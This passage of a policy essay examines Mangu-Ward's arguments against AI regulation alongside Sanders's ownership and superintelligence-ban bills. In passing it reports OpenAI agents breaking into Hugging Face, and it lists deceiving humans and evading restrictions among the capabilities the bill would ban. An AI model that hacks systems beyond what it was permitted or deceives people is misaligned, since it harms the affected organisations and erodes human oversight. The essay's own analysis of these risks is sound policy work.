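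The treaty also let its members keep civilian reactors, so limits on weapons didn't have to mean less electricity. Harmful and peaceful uses would be harder to separate with AI, because the same model can tutor a child or help a criminal break into a computer. Inspectors can measure stocks of uranium and plutonium, but anyone who obtains a model's files can copy them. The large data centres where companies train the most advanced systems would be easier to monitor than those files.

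### "This time it's not different"

Mangu-Ward's nuclear analogy is part of a broader claim that AI resembles earlier technologies. She had treated this as an open question in her February 2023 interview with Andreessen, *Marc Andreessen on Artificial Intelligence and the Future* (Mangu-Ward, 2023). She began by telling him that she tended to doubt people who said "this time it's different", then asked whether it was different with AI. When she spoke to Sellgren 14 months later, she had settled on "this time it's not different".

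Neither her opening question nor the published introduction to the Andreessen interview mentions the precautionary principle. The introduction to the video version, Reason's *Marc Andreessen on A.I., Crypto, Nietzsche*, refers to a "predictable panic" about AI and to the government's role in "fostering or destroying innovation". Andreessen did discuss the principle in another interview, Huberman Lab's *Marc Andreessen*, whose episode guide lists it in the same segment as gene editing and nuclear power.

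Her evidence for the claim is mostly about how people react to technology. Besides the office workers who have forgotten life before email, she offered Sellgren the example of guns. She said a typical gun control supporter who goes to a shooting range will almost always come away thinking they may have overstated the fear. In the same way, people who find AI frightening in the abstract are not scared when Gmail finishes their sentences.

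Fear that fades with familiarity may have been exaggerated, but people also get used to real dangers. A gun is just as lethal after a visit to the range, and a supervised range teaches people little about what guns do elsewhere. Likewise, using a harmless email feature teaches people little about superintelligence. Mangu-Ward's concession about frightened developers also weakens the comparison, because if familiarity reliably calmed people, those who build AI should be among the least worried.

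Two of her anecdotes suggest that AI may leave people less time to adjust than email did. *Reason*'s staff asked for years whether automatic transcription was good enough to use, and the answer was no until, "all of a sudden", it was yes. Image generators then improved so quickly that she could see the difference between pictures made early and late in the production of a single issue. Muddling through is harder when a system suddenly becomes capable, because people have less time to notice and correct mistakes.

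### Failed forecasts and the people left to hear them

Mangu-Ward told Sellgren that people have always believed the world was ending, and that every major religion and political philosophy has a version of the idea. Bailey provides a more specific list of failed predictions:

- In 1963, the philosopher Bertrand Russell put the odds at about three to one against humanity surviving the century, because of nuclear war.
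- In 1968, the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s.
- In 1970, S. Dillon Ripley, the secretary of the Smithsonian Institution, predicted that 75 percent of animal species would be extinct before 2000.
- In 2002, the geologist Colin Campbell predicted that oil production would peak around 2022, leading to war, starvation and "possibly even the extinction of homo sapiens".

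Bailey concludes that people should take fears about AI "with a grain of salt". The obvious objection is that people can only observe failed predictions of human extinction, because no one would survive a correct one.

A simple calculation, using Russell's forecast, shows how much this matters. Suppose that in 1963 someone thought it equally likely that Russell was right, with a 25 percent chance of survival, or that an optimist was right, with a 99 percent chance. When humanity reached 2000, ordinary probability theory would reduce the credence in Russell's view from 50 percent to about 20 percent:

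0.25 ÷ (0.25 + 0.99) ≈ 0.20

According to the strongest version of the survivor objection, this reduction is a mistake. Anyone able to do the calculation in 2000 would have found that humanity had survived, whichever view was right, so the credence should stay at 50 percent.

Philosophers disagree about whether to go that far. John Leslie imagined a prisoner who survives a firing squad because every marksman misses. The prisoner couldn't have observed his own death, but he still has good reason to suspect that the marksmen missed on purpose. By the same reasoning, humanity's survival is some evidence that the danger was smaller than Russell thought. It can't refute him, since he gave humanity a one in four chance of surviving.

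The objection doesn't apply to most of Bailey's list. Many people would have survived Ehrlich's famines or Ripley's extinctions and could have confirmed the predictions, so their failure is evidence that prominent experts can be badly wrong about disasters. Campbell mentioned human extinction only as a possibility, and survivors could have observed the wars and starvation he also expected.

Some warnings also don't come true because people act on them, as may have happened with Kennedy's. Ehrlich's didn't come true partly because farmers adopted new crop varieties and grew much more food, the kind of progress Mangu-Ward wants to protect. Bailey's list is therefore a good reason to distrust confident predictions of catastrophe, but weak evidence about how likely extinction is.

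## Facebook, Sanders and government control of AI companies

In June 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, proposed that the American public should own half of the country's largest AI companies. Each company would pay a one-time 50 percent tax in shares instead of cash. The shares would go into a sovereign wealth fund, an investment fund that a government owns on its citizens' behalf. Sanders wrote in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, a *New York Times* opinion article, that the federal government would get voting shares and equal representation on each board, so that it could block decisions that hurt citizens. Mangu-Ward replied in her July 2026 column, calling the plan "the worst idea Bernie Sanders has ever had".

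Sanders argues that AI companies built their models from humanity's books, songs, journalism, computer code and conversations, mostly without permission or payment. He says this amounts to theft from millions of people, and that the public should share in the proceeds as Norwegians and Alaskans share in oil revenue. He also objects to a handful of billionaires deciding AI's future. He notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have themselves suggested public funds with a stake in AI. Early in the article he mentions a "very real fear" that AI smarter than humans could function independently, with potentially catastrophic results.

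Sanders introduced the bill on 18 June. According to its official summary, *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, a seven-member commission would vote the shares. The president would nominate the members from a list supplied by Congress, the Senate would confirm them, and no more than four could belong to one party. One seat would be for an expert in AI safety. Sanders estimates the fund would be worth $7 trillion. It would pay out 5 percent a year, or $350 billion, a little over $1,000 for each American.

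### What AI companies owe the public

In her column for Reason, Mangu-Ward compares Sanders's argument to President Barack Obama's 2012 remark about business owners, "you didn't build that". She took Obama to mean that private success depends on public roads and schools, which gives the state a moral claim on the profits. She thinks he was wrong, and that Sanders stretches the claim from public services to everything people have ever written. She grants that AI companies' use of intellectual property invites scrutiny, but insists that "influence does not create ownership". She argues that everyone works with ideas and inventions from the past, so if using them created a debt, nobody would fully own what they made.

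Her argument works well against giving the shares to the federal government. If a company unlawfully copied a novelist's book, it owes the novelist money, and a federal fund would not repay that debt. But Sanders complains about unpaid use, which is more specific than influence. Governments also tax profits without claiming to have produced them, so someone could reject Sanders's account of where AI came from and still want the fund for its dividends or voting power.

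Mangu-Ward also blames Republicans for making federal ownership seem normal. She says President Donald Trump's administration converted grants into a stake of roughly 10 percent in the chipmaker Intel and obtained a "golden share" in U.S. Steel that gives Washington unusual power over the company. She writes that the right calls this national security and the left calls it democracy, but both want "shares, seats, vetoes, and a cut of the upside". Her examples point to a practical problem for Sanders, because the president would nominate the people who vote the public's shares, and Sanders's supporters might distrust that president.

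Her broadest objection is that Sanders's plan depends on "a fantasy of certainty" about which firms matter, what they will become, and whether government control would discipline or entrench them. The bill avoids part of this problem because Congress would not have to guess which firms will matter. The tax applies to any company with at least $200 million in annual AI revenue, including companies that reach that level later.

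Entrenchment is a harder problem for Sanders. Once the fund paid every American, voters would lose income whenever the big AI companies lost value. The commission would have to promote both public safety and financial solvency, which could conflict. If a safety rule cut the companies' value by a third, the annual payout would fall by about $117 billion. A founder whose company was approaching $200 million in sales would also have a reason to stop growing.

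Nathan E. Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good*, share Senator Bernie Sanders's fear of concentrated power and agree that control of AI is one of the most important questions facing democracy. They don't rule out the government taking company stock, but think there are better ways to achieve his goals.

None of Mangu-Ward's objections to the ownership plan concerns extinction. Sanders presented the plan partly as a way to slow AI development, saying in his office's statement, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, that the American people "must have the ability to slow it down". Her objections are good reasons to think that public ownership is a clumsy way to do this, but they don't settle whether AI development needs to be slowed.

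### The Facebook forecast

Mangu-Ward's main historical evidence is what she calls "the great Facebook panic of the 2010s". She says serious people came to see Facebook as a public utility, too large and too central to civic life to remain merely private. In 2019, Senator Elizabeth Warren proposed treating large technology companies as "platform utilities" and separating the platforms from businesses that used them. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, later sued Facebook, alleging that it had illegally maintained a monopoly in personal social networking by buying Instagram and WhatsApp.

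She says these critics assumed that Facebook's dominance would last unless Washington intervened. But she cites Pew Research figures showing that the share of American teenagers who used Facebook fell from 71 percent in 2014–15 to 32 percent in 2022. She adds that a federal court ruled in November 2025 that the FTC had not proved that Meta, Facebook's parent company, held monopoly power. She thinks that turning Facebook into a regulated utility might have made its dominance permanent.

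The figures on teenagers are weaker evidence than they look, because Meta also owns Instagram and WhatsApp. A teenager who gave up Facebook for Instagram still used a Meta product, so some of the company's power may have shifted between its products instead of fading. Teenagers are also only one group of users. The court ruling is better evidence for her, since the FTC's case was about Meta as a whole, including the companies it had bought. But the FTC's failure to prove a monopoly in one market does not show that Meta lacks power over advertising or public debate.

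Her warning about utilities has some historical support. For much of the twentieth century, American regulators treated the telephone company AT&T as a lawful monopoly, and their rules helped keep competitors out. But the proposals she describes were meant to break companies up. Warren wanted to separate platforms from the businesses on them, and the FTC wanted Meta to give up Instagram and WhatsApp. These proposals might have been unnecessary or harmful, but they would not obviously have protected Facebook's dominance.

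Even if she is right about Facebook, a mistaken forecast about market share is weak evidence about whether people could lose control of an AI system. Users could reduce Facebook's dominance by leaving, but cancelling an account wouldn't protect anyone from a superintelligence, which could harm even people who had never used it. The danger also doesn't depend on which company wins. If today's leading developer loses its users, as Facebook lost teenagers, a rival may build the same kind of system. Uncertainty about which firms will matter is therefore a good reason not to buy half of them, but it gives us little reason to expect that they will all be safe.

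### Regulatory capture

Mangu-Ward had already made a case against regulators in her 2024 introduction to Reason's AI issue, mostly by quoting other people. She quoted Vinge, who told the magazine in 2007 that governments would struggle to block the Singularity, though he found it somewhat more plausible that they would pervert it. "They are certainly trying," Mangu-Ward commented. She also quoted Lukianoff, of the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, who had testified to Congress that February. Lukianoff feared a government monopoly on advanced AI or, more likely, regulatory capture and an oligopoly that "privileges a handful of existing players". He thought a government with that much influence over AI could use it to censor people and distort the production of knowledge.

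Regulatory capture can happen without bribery. Suppose an agency must license every advanced AI system. Its staff need technical knowledge, and most people who have it work for the leading companies. Those companies can afford to send experts to every consultation, so the agency writes requirements that suit their methods. A new company then has to hire a compliance department before it can sell anything. The established companies face less competition, even though the regulation looks strict to the public.

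Sanders and Lukianoff both worry that a few people will control AI, but Sanders expects this to happen if the government stays out, and Lukianoff if it gets involved. Lukianoff's warning applies strongly to the ownership plan, which would give federal appointees votes in every large AI company and a financial interest in those companies' success. It also applies to licensing, but less to rules that place little burden on small companies. Keeping the government out would not protect against a developer losing control of its own system, so someone worried about extinction has to weigh that risk against the risk of capture.

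### Government surveillance

Mangu-Ward gave Sellgren two reasons for fearing AI. One was extinction, and the other was what she calls "the Ron Bailey concern", after her colleague's extreme worry about governments using AI for surveillance. She thinks he is right. Governments and companies already collect far more information than people can sort through, and she believes this limit has protected everyone's privacy. AI removes that protection because it is very good at sorting.

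A hypothetical city with 10,000 cameras would record 240,000 hours of video a day. Watching all of it would take 30,000 people working eight-hour shifts, so most of it would go unseen. Software that could search the video for one person's face would give the police a record of that person's movements without anyone watching the rest.

Mangu-Ward said China had already used such technology against the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority, and that Bailey was "almost certainly right to fear it here" too. She wasn't sure how to solve the problem. Sellgren suggested that governments might be too incompetent to use the technology well. Mangu-Ward agreed that a state trying to watch everyone would do it badly, but called this "the coldest comfort" and said that good intentions carried out poorly could also harm people.

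She and Sanders agree on this point. In his *Wall Street Journal* article *AI Is a Threat to Everything the American People Hold Dear*, Sanders warns that AI can analyse personal information at unprecedented speed and scale. He quotes the technology billionaire Larry Ellison, who predicted that citizens would be "on their best behavior" because of constant recording.

Limits on government use of AI would fit Mangu-Ward's position well. Congress could, for example, require police to get a warrant before using AI to search location records for a person's movements. That would restrict the state without stopping companies from selling AI tutors or medical tools, so people would give up few of AI's benefits. It would also be a precaution. She thinks Americans should worry about this kind of surveillance before it reaches them, because another government has already used it and the technology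 makes it possible. She is evidently willing to act on some harms that have not yet happened at home, at least when the state would cause them. AI safety advocates ask for similar foresight about companies, although they can't point to a past case of an AI taking control from humans.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders responded more directly to the fear of losing control in September 2026, when he and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, proposed the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. They announced it on 3 September and introduced it on 23 September. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban on superintelligence.

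The bill defines superintelligence more broadly than most AI safety advocates do. Stan (2026) reports in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that it covers any system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, and any system able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. An early summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, also included systems that only match human performance across a broad range of tasks.

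The bill also bans systems with any of six "precursor" characteristics, meaning traits that could lead to superintelligence. They include the capacity to:

- automate or greatly accelerate AI research and development
- get around restrictions in order to hack into computers
- help someone design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons
- deceive humans
- modify its own functions

Work on other advanced systems would stop at once and resume only after a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set safety rules. The pause would cover systems trained with at least 10^25 computing operations, a low threshold by current standards. A data centre with 100,000 chips, each performing 10^15 useful operations a second, would reach it in about 28 hours.

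After the pause, a company would need a federal charter to build or sell advanced AI. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that it would also have to submit its plans before development and get final approval before public release. This is close to the strong form of the precautionary principle, since the company could not go ahead until the department was satisfied. The ban on superintelligence is even stricter, because no evidence of safety would lift it. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison.

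The sponsors rely heavily on what AI companies have admitted. Sanders (2026), in *Pause AI Development NOW*, describes the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face and quotes Anthropic's Dario Amodei calling AI systems "unpredictable and difficult to control". He concludes that it would be irresponsible to let the companies make their systems more advanced. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders adds in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic all promised to stop or pause if their technology outran their safeguards, and accuses them of taking no meaningful steps to keep those promises. The accusation is too sweeping, because OpenAI had paused part of its training after the Hugging Face incident. But a company that makes such a promise also decides when it applies, and Casar told reporters that no other industry works that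 way.

Mangu-Ward can't easily dismiss this evidence. She told Sellgren that she didn't care what politicians found frightening but was inclined to listen to frightened developers, and Sanders is mostly repeating what developers have said. Some of them support his bill. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who said that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that "we shouldn't be playing such games". Rent seeking probably doesn't explain his position, because the bill would stop OpenAI's most advanced work.

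Many people who worry about AI, including Amodei, still don't want a ban. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the bill's sponsors but preferred "a more measured approach". Casar acknowledged that some critics oppose a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. The bill directs the government to seek such an agreement, but the domestic pause would take effect whether or not one is reached.

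### Schlangen's criticism

Del Schlangen criticised the bill in Reason on 19 November 2026. The article does not state Mangu-Ward's views. Schlangen objects that the bill appears to ban systems for what they could do rather than for harm they have done. It would bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that showed even one of the six characteristics. The sponsors said in their press release that today's models can hack into computers and automate AI research. Schlangen concludes from this that the bill would outlaw AI that leading laboratories have already developed. The criminal penalties cover reckless as well as intentional violations.

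Banning something for what it could do can be reasonable. Governments forbid people to keep plutonium at home without waiting for an explosion, and a law that punished only completed harm would be useless against extinction. Schlangen's objection that the ban is too broad is stronger. Plutonium has few household uses, but a model that can find weaknesses in software can help a bank fix them as well as help a criminal break in. Almost any chatbot can deceive someone if asked to bluff in a game. Read literally, the ban on possession could also stop researchers from keeping a dangerous model to study it.

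Casar says the bill would not pause all AI, and he is excited about possible medical breakthroughs. Mangu-Ward's argument from opportunity cost still applies, because the bill could remove useful systems along with dangerous ones. The sponsors could spare more of the useful systems by defining the characteristics more narrowly and setting a level of ability at which each one counts. That would weaken her argument against the bill, and the dispute would again be about how likely a catastrophe is.

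### Disclosure and voluntary standards

Governments can also regulate AI without owning companies or banning systems. They can require a developer to publish a safety framework, a document explaining which dangers it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. They can also require it to report serious incidents, such as a model breaking into another company's computers. Common Dreams reports on a lighter approach, the Stop Rogue AI Act, proposed by Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican. The act would have a federal standards institute publish voluntary guidelines for using AI agents safely.

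Most of Mangu-Ward's arguments don't apply to these measures. A reporting rule doesn't give the government shares or require anyone to predict which company will succeed. It doesn't keep products off the market either, so the public gives up little. Regulatory capture is still possible because large companies could lobby for long forms that small ones can't afford to complete, but legislators can limit the damage by exempting small developers. Voluntary guidelines impose even less of a burden, though careless companies are the least likely to follow them.

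Disclosure would help with the forgiveness she asks for, because people can forgive a company's mistake, or stop buying from the company, only if they know about the mistake. Muddling through also depends on learning from failures, and competitors can't learn from an incident that a developer keeps secret.

She could answer that companies should disclose these things voluntarily, and that a reporting rule would be the first step toward licences and vetoes. Her remark that innocent-sounding guardrails lead somewhere darker, as she thinks they did with nuclear power, suggests this objection. Regulations do sometimes grow, but so could the limits on government surveillance that fit her views, and legislators can repeal a reporting rule if it becomes too expensive. To oppose the rule, she would need evidence that disclosure requirements usually turn into something worse, and the Facebook case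 doesn't provide it.
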